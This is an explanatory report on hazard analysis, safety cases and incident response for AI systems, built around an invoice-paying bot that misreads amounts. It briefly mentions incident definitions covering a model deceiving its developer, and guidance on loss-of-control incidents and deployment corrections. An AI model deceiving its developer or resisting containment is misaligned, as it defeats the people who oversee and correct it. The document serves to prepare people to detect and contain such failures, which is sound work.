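This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. They would no longer be independent if the purchasing department started to fill in order amounts by scanning suppliers' order confirmations with the same reader. A decimal comma could then produce the same wrong amount in both places. The amounts would match, so the error would pass the check, and the company could be back to nearly two overpayments a day.

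### System-theoretic process analysis

In the decimal error, the software robot pays the amount it receives from the reader, as its programmer intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems in which harm can arise without a broken part. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA covers unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly.

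The team first lists the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers, which can be people or software, and shows the commands each gives and the feedback each receives. The invoice robot is a controller, its command is "pay this amount", and its feedback is the reader's output.

Next, the team works out how each command could be unsafe. Google engineers, writing for USENIX, list four possibilities, which apply to the robot as follows:

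- It does not make a payment that is due, and the supplier stops deliveries.
- It pays the wrong amount.
- It pays at the wrong time, such as before the goods arrive.
- It stops too soon, halfway through a batch of payments.

The decimal error is a case of the wrong amount. Finally, the team looks for ways this could happen. The robot's rules or feedback could be wrong, its command could get lost, or the payment program could malfunction. Here the feedback is wrong, so a team that tested only the robot would find no fault.

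Google had a similar failure in 2021. One of its programs automatically reduced the computing resources reserved for internal services that seemed not to need them. Incorrect feedback made an important service appear to use far less than it did, so the program, working as designed, calculated a much smaller allowance for it. The system delayed the change for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a notice. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

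The purchase-order check has the same potential weakness, because holding a suspicious payment helps only if somebody finds out about it. The team should decide who gets notified of each held payment, and the robot should never release a payment just because time has passed.

### What happens when engineers use these methods on machine learning

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They asked for first reactions to FMEA and STPA, so the study can't show how well either method works in practice. Their reactions to the structure were mostly positive, but participants foresaw difficulties. The functions of a large model's parts are hard to list because what the model has learned is spread throughout the network. FMEA also requires a score for likelihood, and one researcher said that for some risks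 there was no way to know whether it was 10% or 90%. STPA seemed better at including people and organisations, but participants expected it to need more training and coordination, and they wanted evidence that it worked before adopting it.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, reported similar obstacles from eight interviews. Teams used formal hazard analysis mainly where regulators required it, and typically kept the results in spreadsheets updated by hand. One interviewee complained that the work never ends because the system has changed by the time a review is finished. Another said that colleagues left a designer out of hazard discussions because his job title did not contain "AI".

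In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three kinds of real system: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, software that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators used by artists. The basic steps still worked, but the researchers had to adapt them. For example, a warning system that is officially only advisory becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow its warnings. Analysts using STPA also usually assume that a system's abilities are fixed, but retraining or wider use can change what an AI system does and leave its safeguards out of date. The invoice team should therefore repeat its analysis if it retrains the reader or starts to use it for credit notes. The lead researcher carried out all three analyses, so they do not show how well an ordinary product team would apply the method.

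Google's engineers report that analyzing a system with STPA takes them engineer-weeks, and that they have found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems before those scenarios caused an outage. This is the best sign so far that STPA is practical for large software systems, but it is the company's own account and doesn't compare STPA with another method on the same systems.

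Language models could make the work cheaper. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. For 20 stakeholder groups, the analysis produced 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which the researchers merged into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One less obvious hazard was that the app might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. The researchers designed controls for three of the 50 hazards and then examined how those controls could fail. They realised that their monitoring dashboard would do little good unless somebody was required to check it regularly. The researchers worked through this single example themselves and did not test the method with working engineers.

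A model may also leave out hazards without anyone noticing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. A language model fills in the entries and an engineer judges them. Three controllers with two commands each and four types of unsafe action would produce 24 entries, and the model couldn't skip one unnoticed. But if the team forgot to list the payments clerk as a controller, the software would create no entries for the clerk.

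### Ranking the possible preventive steps

Hazard analysis usually suggests more preventive steps than a team can afford. Hong and colleagues consider steps that prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss. With warnings added at the end, the options for the decimal error are:

1. Remove the hazard. Suppliers send electronic invoices with the amount in a data field, so the bot doesn't have to read it from a page.
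2. Make the error less likely. The company retrains the reader on invoices with decimal commas.
3. Keep the error from causing a loss. The robot holds payments that don't fit the purchase order.
4. Limit the loss. The bot stops when it has paid out 125,000 dollars in an hour.
5. Warn the user. A message reminds clerks that the reader may misread foreign invoices.

Warnings come last because they leave the hazard in place and rely on somebody to notice it. The bot pays an invoice every 18 seconds, so a clerk could not check each one even after reading the warning.

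Retraining probably deserves less trust than its place in the list suggests. The National Academies committee points out that statistical learning tends to do well on common cases by allowing more mistakes on rare ones, so the retrained reader might handle German invoices correctly but do worse on some other unusual format. The purchase-order check works regardless of why the amount is wrong, and it is much easier to test. Electronic invoices would be better still, but some suppliers will keep sending paper, so the company needs the check anyway.

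### A complete entry in the risk register

The team can now write its entry for the decimal error. The precedent is the invented trading program from the search of past incidents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The reader returns an amount ten times too high, and the robot pays it |
| Precedent | A trading program flooded a stock exchange with unintended orders |
| Shared conditions | The software commits money without approval for each transaction, a wrong value is still valid in form, and nothing limits the total |
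| Preventive step | The robot holds any payment above the unpaid balance on the purchase order, and a clerk confirms every part payment. An hourly limit of 125,000 dollars applies to the bot as a whole |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Evidence that the step works | The check stopped all 150 doctored invoices in the auditor's latest test |
| Signal that an assumption has failed | The check catches no misread amounts for three working days, or more than ten in one day |
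| Response | The clerk on duty pauses the payment queue, and the programmer puts a doctored invoice through the check |

The test needs 150 invoices because the fault tree relied on the check missing at most one error in 50. A check that missed exactly one in 50 would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 150 (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 100 invoices, the chance would be 13%. The doctored invoices also have to resemble real ones, so some should be part payments.

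The signal comes from the same estimates, which imply that the check should catch about two misread amounts a day. If the errors arrive at random, the chance of three days without any is about one in 400. A gap that long could therefore mean that the check has stopped working, or that the purchasing department has started to scan order confirmations with the same reader. A sudden rise would suggest that the invoices have changed. The new format in the earlier example would produce about 100 misread amounts a day.

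*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* similarly links each failure mode to its causes, observable signals and controls. The car industry's method also includes a deadline for each action and confirmation that it worked, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2023). Companies often start a new analysis from an old one with lessons from earlier products. This saves time, but Barsalou warns against copying the old scores because they may not fit the new product.

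### From the register to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* explains, the developers break a main claim down into smaller claims and provide evidence for those. For the invoice bot, the main claim might be that decimal errors cost the company less than 5,000 dollars a month on average. The register entry supplies much of the material:

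| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reader makes a tenfold error on no more than one invoice in 1,000 | Clerks compare a large random sample of readings with the original pages |
| The check misses no more than one of these errors in 50 | The auditor's test with 150 doctored invoices |
| The amounts on purchase orders never come from the reader | The purchasing program's record of who typed in each amount |

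If all three claims are true, the company makes one overpayment every 25 working days. At 4,500 dollars each, the errors cost about 3,800 dollars in a month of 21 working days.

An outsider can look through an argument set out like this for missing claims or weak evidence, and can see what would make the main claim false. If the new format affected one invoice in twenty, the check would miss about two errors a day, and the cost would reach nearly 190,000 dollars a month. The evidence about the check would still be sound, but the claim about the reader would no longer be true. The Carnegie Mellon slides list this as a general difficulty with safety cases, since developers have to produce the argument and evidence again when the system changes.

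Developers of automated vehicles have to make such arguments about many more hazards. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the whole system. According to the National Academies committee, the case includes design decisions, risk assessments, testing and preventive measures, with evidence and reasoning for every safety claim. The Carnegie Mellon slides describe UL 4600 as an exception among safety standards, most of which were not designed with machine learning in mind.

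ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise in a vehicle when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as specified but fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, test the vehicle in known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring it after launch. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, suitable training and test data, an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring once it is in use.

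Following a standard does not prove that a product is safe. According to the Carnegie Mellon slides, many medical products certified by the US Food and Drug Administration have later been recalled for safety reasons. The slides treat a good development process as indirect evidence of safety, and note that most standards also require evidence of safe behaviour in the field.

### When the documents become a ritual

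A team can complete every document and still have a disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are especially prone to this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed seven astronauts. Nobody needed to break the rules for this to happen. Engineers had openly recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers who warned about the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to prove it was safe.

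Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to deliver, treating past success as proof of safety, warnings that do not reach the people who can act on them, and oversight that loses its independence. They also find these causes in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and see all four in today's AI companies.

The invoice company's hourly limit could drift in the same way. Suppose genuine payments trip it at the end of every quarter, so the head of payments raises it from 125,000 dollars to 150,000. Nothing bad happens, and the register contains the new limit, the date and a signature. But the new limit would not have stopped the bot in the earlier example, which paid out 145,000 dollars an hour once the invoice format changed.

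Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests on an analogy. They chose three disasters that had been investigated unusually thoroughly, and these can show how organisations drift but not how often drift ends in disaster. The behaviour they see in AI companies could also be a sign of organisations learning under difficult conditions. Interviews by Martelaro and colleagues provide a little more direct evidence of ritual, with a consultant complaining that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer staff. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a related problem called practical drift, in which people gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. In that case, the register might still list a limit of 125,000 dollars while clerks routinely switch it off.

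Barkett and colleagues suggest telling learning from drift by checking whether changes to a company's safety policies follow new safety information or competitive events. The invoice company could do this on a small scale by recording the reason and the evidence for each new limit. If the limit rises whenever payments are late and never because of a test, the company is probably drifting.

Barkett and colleagues argue that more rules alone are unlikely to help, because organisations can drift while following existing rules. They recommend that the people with authority to stop a launch should not answer to managers under pressure to ship, and that safety objections should receive written replies. At the invoice company, the auditor could have the final say on raising the limit, since the head of payments has to get payments out on time.

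Each entry should also be worded so that it can be tested. "The check stops all 150 doctored invoices" is testable because one payment that gets through proves it false. "We will monitor the reader's accuracy" is too vague for any result to show that the team failed to do it. A testable entry specifies a procedure that someone other than the owner can carry out, the result that would count as failure, and when to repeat the test, such as after every retraining.

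Even this test could become routine if the team used the same 150 invoices every time. The auditor could write new invoices for each test and occasionally slip one with the company's own account number into the live queue without warning. If the bot paid it, the company would lose nothing, and the clerks would have to respond as they would to a real overpayment.

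## What should an incident response plan settle in advance?

An incident response plan should settle before launch who has the authority to stop the system, what counts as a sign of trouble, what to run in the system's place, when to restart it and whom to tell. If a clerk suspects that an invoice bot is overpaying suppliers, for example, the company may keep losing money while people argue about who can stop the bot.

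Most incident response guidance for AI builds on older advice about computer security. The best-known guide comes from NIST, the US standards agency. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply when a bot misreads an amount and no attacker is involved. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes NIST's plans for separate guidance on attacks against AI systems and on misuse or malfunction.

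Malfunctions deserve their own guidance because they are common. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). The share may be lower for today's AI agents, since the Agent Incident Registry lists more real-world attacks than failures with no attacker.

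The guides agree that a team should assign roles and choose triggers in advance, but they differ on containment. Microsoft puts containment before investigation. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between quick recovery and thorough investigation, because a team can sometimes learn more by watching an attacker for a while. A misread invoice involves no attacker, so the invoice company has little reason to delay containment. The Japan AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), is more concerned about companies shutting down too much. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for developers of the most capable models, gives options ranging from blocking one user to destroying the model.

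### What triggers the plan

Suppose a billing service that many suppliers use introduces a new invoice layout, and the reader starts making a tenfold error on 5% of all invoices. This causes ten overpayments an hour of 4,500 dollars each. The company's two main safeguards no longer work, for the reasons described earlier. The amounts on purchase orders come from the same reader, and the hourly limit, now 150,000 dollars, is too high to stop the bot.

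The company might learn of the problem from a person or an automatic monitor. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two at Microsoft for incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Monitors for the generative AI services also raised more false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents they reported, against 3.8% for monitors of the other services.

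One reason is that many of the AI services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect slow responses and failed requests, but reports of wrong answers often came from users. These figures come from one company and end in early 2024, so monitoring may have improved since.

Reports from people were also more likely to reach the wrong team. In the same study, 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported had to be transferred to another team, compared with about 9% of those reported by monitors. A supplier who writes to the invoice company about an overpayment could easily reach the wrong department. The plan should give suppliers one address for payment problems and name the person who reads the messages every morning and afternoon.

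The company also needs an alarm, since few suppliers will write within the hour. Suppose a program counts the payments each hour that are more than five times what the supplier usually bills. There are normally two, and the new layout adds ten. If unusual payments arrive at random, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Payments that set off the alarm | False alarms | Chance of noticing the new layout in its first full hour |
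|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3 or 4 a month | 98% |
| 8 or more | 1 every 4 months | 91% |

The company chooses eight. O'Brien and colleagues warn about alert fatigue, and clerks who get a false alarm nearly every week will probably stop checking the payments that triggered it.

### The cost of delay

The loss depends on how long the company takes to notice the fault and then to stop the bot:

overpayments = 45,000 dollars an hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

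If the new layout arrives at the start of the day, the possible outcomes include these:

| How the company finds out | Time until the wrong payments stop | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the day's total, 1.45 million dollars instead of 1 million | 10 hours | 450,000 dollars |
| The hourly alarm goes off, but the IT department takes two hours to stop the bot | 3 hours | 135,000 dollars |
| The hourly alarm goes off, and a clerk stops the bot within 15 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | About 56,000 dollars |

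Suppliers will probably return much of this money, but the company has to find each overpayment and ask for it back. A supplier that is close to bankruptcy may not be able to repay.

Microsoft aims to reduce active harm within the first hour. An hour is too slow for this bot, because a delay that long after the alarm would bring the overpayments to $90,000. A team should set its own target based on how quickly its system does harm.

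### Severity levels

Severity levels determine how fast people should act and whom they should wake. Nelson and colleagues suggest ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the effect on operations and how easily the organisation can recover, rather than handling them in the order they arrive. Microsoft notes that the same kind of error can differ greatly in severity, since false medical information can do far more harm than a false answer to a trivia question.

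The invoice company uses three levels:

| Level | What has happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The bot may still be making wrong payments, or has overpaid by more than 50,000 dollars in total | A clerk pauses the queue immediately, and the finance director hears within an hour |
| Medium | The wrong payments have stopped, and the total is smaller | The head of payments takes charge the same day |
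| Low | A safeguard stopped a wrong payment | The clerk logs it for the weekly review |

The first estimate of severity is often too low. A supplier's email about a $4,500 overpayment looks like a medium-severity incident, but there may be fifty such overpayments. The company therefore treats every report as high severity until somebody has checked other recent payments. Nelson and colleagues call estimating the size of an incident one of the hardest parts of a response, and warn that after a superficial search the incident can continue elsewhere.

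### Who may stop the system

The team decided in its pre-mortem that any clerk at the invoice company may pause the queue without asking permission. O'Brien and colleagues describe a precedent at Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it. Amazon later gave its customer service staff similar authority to withdraw a product after reports of defects.

A rough calculation supports giving clerks the authority to pause the queue. With the new layout, 15 minutes of hesitation during a fault costs the company 11,250 dollars. If a needless pause costs 300 dollars in staff time, a clerk should pause the queue whenever the chance of such a fault is above 2.7%. But clerks will still hesitate if their manager complains about every false alarm. For the same reason, Microsoft advises companies to make it safe for staff to raise concerns early.

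Restarting calls for more caution, so the company requires both the head of payments and the auditor to approve it. The auditor is included because the head of payments will be under pressure to clear the backlog.

The plan should also say who directs the response. Microsoft recommends an incident commander who listens to the experts and makes the decisions, but who doesn't have to know the most about the technology. The plan should name a deputy too, in case the commander is unreachable.

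An incident response plan should specify which restrictions on a system take effect automatically and which people impose manually. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions for failures that move too fast for people to respond or cause irreversible harm, and manual ones for failures that preset thresholds don't cover. Nelson and colleagues also want responders to be able to act manually even when automatic measures exist.

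The Japan AI Safety Institute envisages eventually giving software a much larger role, with an AI system that analyses an incident, chooses how to contain it and learns from the result. In one hypothetical scenario, the system traces a fault to mislabelled training data and restores the model before anybody intervenes. These scenarios illustrate the idea but are not evidence that it works, and an AI system that stops other systems could itself make mistakes. The invoice bot's hourly spending limit is a much simpler automatic stop, and a clerk can understand why it stopped the bot.

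### How to contain a system that has learned its behaviour

Finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks, so Brennen recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. The plan describes what to do with the system in the meantime. The team can return to an earlier model, narrow where the system operates, hand its work to rules or people, or shut it down.

Rolling back to an earlier model works when an update caused the problem. Chen and colleagues found that engineers resolved 15.2% of serious generative AI incidents by rolling back software or settings. But a rollback would not help the invoice company, because its problem came from a new invoice layout, which last month's version of the reader would probably misread too.

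Limiting what the system handles keeps the unaffected part running. A robotaxi company might keep its cars out of heavy rain or off one difficult junction. The invoice company could hold back only the invoices in the new layout, about 100 a day. At two minutes each, clerks could enter them by hand in a little over three hours.

This only works if the company can tell which invoices have the new layout. The Japan AI Safety Institute rates systems on observability, which is how well people can follow what the system does, and controllability, which is how precisely they can intervene. If the company can stop its bot but can't identify the affected invoices, it has to pause all 2,000 a day to hold back 100. Even if it can identify them, wrong payments will continue until the bot is stopped, which may take too long if only the IT department can do it. Recording the layout of each invoice and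 adding a separate hold for each supplier would address both weaknesses.

If the team cannot isolate the problem, it needs another way to do the system's work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and their customers agree beforehand on a fallback, which could be an older model, conventional software or human operators. For the invoice bot, a simple rule could pay regular bills, such as rent, when the amount matches the previous month's. Clerks could handle the rest, but there may not be enough of them. At two minutes per invoice, 2,000 invoices take 67 hours, nearly as much as seven clerks can work in a ten-hour day. A company that kept only two clerks after it bought the bot would have to decide which suppliers to pay first.

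RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible. At the invoice company, a clerk can pause everything in the first few minutes, and the programmer can then lift the pause for suppliers that the new layout does not affect.

Each temporary measure should have an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours from a temporary one that might last two weeks. Without a date, the clerks could still be typing in the new invoices a year later, or somebody could quietly lift the hold before the reader has improved. Microsoft similarly says that lists of blocked inputs help in an emergency but fail as a permanent defence because attackers adapt.

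### When stopping is dangerous

A paused payment queue is a good safe state because the money stays in the company's account and a supplier who waits an hour loses almost nothing. Pausing the queue also doesn't depend on the bot performing well.

Switching off a car in traffic doesn't make it safe. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers 28 metres every second. If it brakes hard in its lane, the vehicle behind may hit it. To stop safely, the car has to find a suitable place, check for cyclists and steer there, possibly with the same cameras and software that have just failed. It has to start this within seconds, before a person in a control room could understand the situation.

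The best way to stop therefore depends on the failure. A car with one dirty camera may be able to drive slowly to a parking space, while a car that has lost its steering can only brake. After a collision, even pulling over can be dangerous, because an injured person may be under the car. Designers have to choose a response for each of these cases in advance and make sure it doesn't rely on the part that failed.

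Stopping many cars at once is also dangerous. If a company sends the same stop command to 500 robotaxis, some will halt at junctions or in front of fire stations. The plan could instead let cars with passengers finish their trips while the rest stay parked, unless the fault makes driving too dangerous.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used AI model could lead to deaths in some industries, because other companies will have built products on it. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer responds to misuse by limiting how often customers can use its model, but exempts customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. This exemption is suitable when the danger comes from other users. If the model gave the emergency services wrong answers, they would need the fallback instead.

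Even pausing the payment queue is safe only for a short time. After a week, some suppliers may stop deliveries, and a hospital with the same bot could run short of medicines. The company's plan lets the queue stay paused for two working days. After that, clerks start paying a short list of essential suppliers by hand.

Stopping the robot partway through a payment can also cause an error. If the robot halts after the payment program has accepted a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again after the restart. The pause button should let the robot finish the payment in progress, which takes at most 18 seconds.

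### What evidence to keep

Repairs can destroy evidence, because installing a new version of the reader or changing a setting may erase the conditions that produced the error. The clerk should pause the queue immediately, and the programmer should then copy the records before changing anything else.

For each doubtful payment, the programmer saves the scanned invoice, the amount the reader returned, the version of the reader and the amount on the purchase order. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as approvals and changes to safeguards. Here, those records would show when and why the head of payments raised the hourly limit.

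Some of these records will exist only if the company decided before the incident to keep them. Microsoft warns that common privacy measures, such as short storage periods and anonymised inputs, leave investigators with less to examine. Invoices contain names and bank details, so the company has a good reason to delete the scans. But if it deletes them after a week and a supplier mentions an overpayment after a month, nobody can check the scan the bot processed. The company might keep scans for 90 days and let only the auditor and the programmer open old ones.

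Nelson and colleagues advise responders to record their own actions too, and to protect those records from later changes. A simple log of who did what and when is enough for most incidents. If a court case seems possible, the company may also need a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled each piece of evidence. Brennen lists nine topics that a response policy should address, including instructions for this and a procedure for reproducing and verifying an incident.

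### When to restart

During the response, the team only needs to know which invoices the fault affects and whether the wrong payments have stopped. A full investigation can come later. Engineers at Microsoft often restored service without fixing the original code fault. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined, code bugs caused 21.5%, but code fixes ended only 7.6%.

Microsoft's guidance divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, responders block the known problem. Over the next 24 hours, they search for related cases and extend the block. They make a lasting correction later, when they understand more. At the invoice company, responders in the second stage would search all recent payments for amounts that look ten times too high, including payments to suppliers that have not complained.

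Nelson and colleagues recommend that teams set criteria for recovery and check restored systems before putting them back into use. Checking a learned system is hard because it can take many test cases. Suppose the programmer retrains the reader, and it then reads 300 invoices in the new layout without an error. A reader that still made mistakes on 1% of them would have about a 5% chance of passing this test. With 100 such invoices a day, that error rate would mean about one overpayment a day. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company needs about 3,000 invoices without an error, or 30 working days' worth.

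The company can restart the bot for the other 95% of invoices sooner, once the purchase-order check works again and the hourly limit is back at 125,000 dollars. Clerks keep confirming every amount in the new layout, and these confirmations also serve as the test. The auditor may end the extra check once the reader has read 3,000 amounts in a row correctly.

The backlog is another risk. An eight-hour pause leaves 1,600 unpaid invoices, because the bot normally pays 200 an hour. If the company runs it faster to catch up, genuine payments could trip the hourly limit, and somebody will want to raise the limit again. Running the bot at its usual speed for a few extra hours each evening is safer.

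### Whom to tell, and by when

The first people to tell are those who can still limit the harm. The bank may be able to stop recent payments, and suppliers can set aside money that isn't theirs. The company that makes the document reader should also be told early, because its other customers may receive invoices in the same layout.

Microsoft advises companies to state what they know, what they suspect and what they are doing about each. In a message to suppliers, a company could say that it paid some invoices twice or in the wrong amount, that it suspects a software error, and that it will send each supplier a corrected statement by Friday. If the team drafts the message before launch, it only has to fill in the details during an incident.

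Some developers also have legal deadlines for reporting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues summarise those in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes certain deaths and injuries and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The RAISE Act's deadline is 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A standing NHTSA order, amended in June 2025, covers crash reports for automated vehicles.

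| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
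| NHTSA's standing order, as amended in June 2025 | Companies responsible for automated vehicles | 5 days for the most serious crashes |

It is uncertain when the European duty will start. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts.

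Article 73 is in a different chapter, so postponing those sections does not by itself postpone the duty to report. But Section 1 sets the rules for which systems are high-risk, and it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report before those rules apply. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, treats the Article 73 duty as beginning in 2026. It also points out that two other EU laws, NIS2 on cybersecurity and DORA on the resilience of the financial sector, may already require reports when an AI incident disrupts essential services or financial firms. A provider in Europe should get legal advice about its own system and prepare to meet the deadlines in any case.

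None of the deadlines in the table would apply to the invoice company. Paying suppliers is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the two state laws cover only developers of advanced models. The company's contracts may still require it to notify its bank, insurer or customers of an incident, so the plan should list those duties.

The plan should authorize someone to send a first report before the cause is known, because a developer may have two days to report an incident that takes weeks to diagnose. It should also require staff to record when the developer first learned of the incident, since legal deadlines often run from that moment.

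### A runbook for the invoice bot

A runbook is a list of steps for one kind of incident. In the study by Chen and colleagues, engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide. This doesn't prove that the guides saved time, because engineers are more likely to have written guides for familiar problems, which may be easier to solve anyway.

Teams can adapt existing templates. City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template for public agencies that divides the response into five phases, from preparation to the work after an incident. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) groups similar steps into four phases. A clerk who has just heard an alarm needs something shorter and more specific. The invoice company's runbook for suspected overpayments fits on one page:

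| Time after the alarm | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Clerk on duty | Compare three of the flagged payments with the scanned invoices. If any amount is wrong, or if there is any doubt, pause the queue |
| 15 minutes | Clerk on duty | Check the bank's website to confirm that payments have stopped. If not, call the bank and block the bot's access to the account |
| 30 minutes | Programmer | Copy the scans, readings, settings and logs before changing anything |
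| 1 hour | Head of payments, or the deputy | Set the severity level, list all suspicious payments and ask the bank to stop those it can |
| 4 hours | Buyer | Contact every overpaid supplier, starting with the largest amounts |
| End of the day | Head of payments and auditor | Decide which invoices the bot may pay tomorrow and which the clerks will enter by hand |
| 2 working days | Clerks | If the queue is still paused, start to pay the essential suppliers by hand |

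The clerk checks the bank's website because the bot's screen might show "paused" while payments continue. Calling the bank gives the clerk a second way to stop the payments without relying on the bot's software. The Japan AI Safety Institute similarly recommends a separate control channel that keeps working when the AI system behaves abnormally.

The first step is more likely to miss a fault that affects fewer payments. With the new layout, about ten of every twelve flagged payments are wrong, so the chance of picking three correct ones is less than 1%. If only one in three were wrong, a clerk could more easily pick three correct ones and leave the queue running, so the clerk would have to check more payments.

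### Rehearsing the plan

In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about an invented AI system. In one scenario that Brennen describes, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects faked videos while people are using it to judge a video with grave international consequences, and the players have to decide what to do. Microsoft also recommends rehearsing unfamiliar situations. O'Brien and colleagues suggest practising for likely and severe incidents, and preparing staff for odd behaviour that fits no known category.

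Neither Brennen nor Microsoft gives figures on whether teams that rehearse respond better. There is good reason to expect some benefit, since a team may find during a rehearsal that a phone number is out of date or that the clerk on duty has no password for the pause button. It is less certain that a discussion around a table makes people faster during a real incident.

The invoice company can measure this itself by timing how long the clerks take to pause the bot after the auditor slips a test invoice into the live queue. Suppose they take 40 minutes in the first drill and 15 in the third. During the incident with the new layout, each minute costs 750 dollars, so the improvement would save about 19,000 dollars.

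The clerks may have learned to recognise the auditor's invoices, so the drills need to vary. In one, the amount could be right but the supplier wrong, an error the hourly alarm would not detect. In another, the pause button could appear to work while the test payments continue, so the clerk has to call the bank. One drill should take place while the head of payments is on holiday, because the deputy may never have opened the plan.

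A robotaxi company can practise emergency stops on a closed track and train control room staff with simulated cars, since it can't rehearse every failure on public roads. Police officers and firefighters could also take part, because they may have to move a stopped car that has nobody inside.

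## How is an incident investigated so that it does not recur?

Writing a post-mortem takes time, so *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's first book on running large computer systems, advises teams to decide in advance which events need one. Google's triggers include any data loss, a repair that takes too long, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the problem.

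### The blameless post-mortem

Suppose the new billing layout reaches the invoice company at 8:00 a.m. A clerk responds to the alarm and pauses the queue at 9:15, after about $56,000 in overpayments.

The timeline in the post-mortem should start months before the new layout arrived, with two changes that did no harm until then. In June, the head of payments raised the hourly limit from $125,000 to $150,000 to let quarter-end payments through. In August, the purchasing department began scanning order confirmations with the bot's own reader, which weakened the purchase-order check.

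The contributing causes are therefore the reader's mistake, the shared reader and the higher limit. The old limit would have kept the overpayments to about 39,000 dollars, so raising it added about 17,000 dollars to the loss, whereas a working check would have prevented nearly the whole loss.

The post-mortem also records what limited the harm, which here was the alarm and the clerk's authority to pause the queue. Without this record, somebody might later remove the alarm as a nuisance. A later chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, shows that post-mortems at Google can also include a section on luck. The invoice company was lucky that the error was tenfold, because the alarm counts only payments more than five times the usual amount and would have missed a threefold error.

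Finally, the team lists its actions:

| Action | Owner | Due | Finished when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing staff type in order amounts by hand | Head of purchasing | 3 days | The purchasing program rejects scanned amounts |
| Spread quarter-end payments over several days and restore the old limit | Head of payments | Before the next quarter ends | A test batch above 125,000 dollars stops the bot |
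| Retrain the reader on the new layout | Engineer who trained the reader | 3 months | The reader gets 3,000 amounts in the new layout right in a row |

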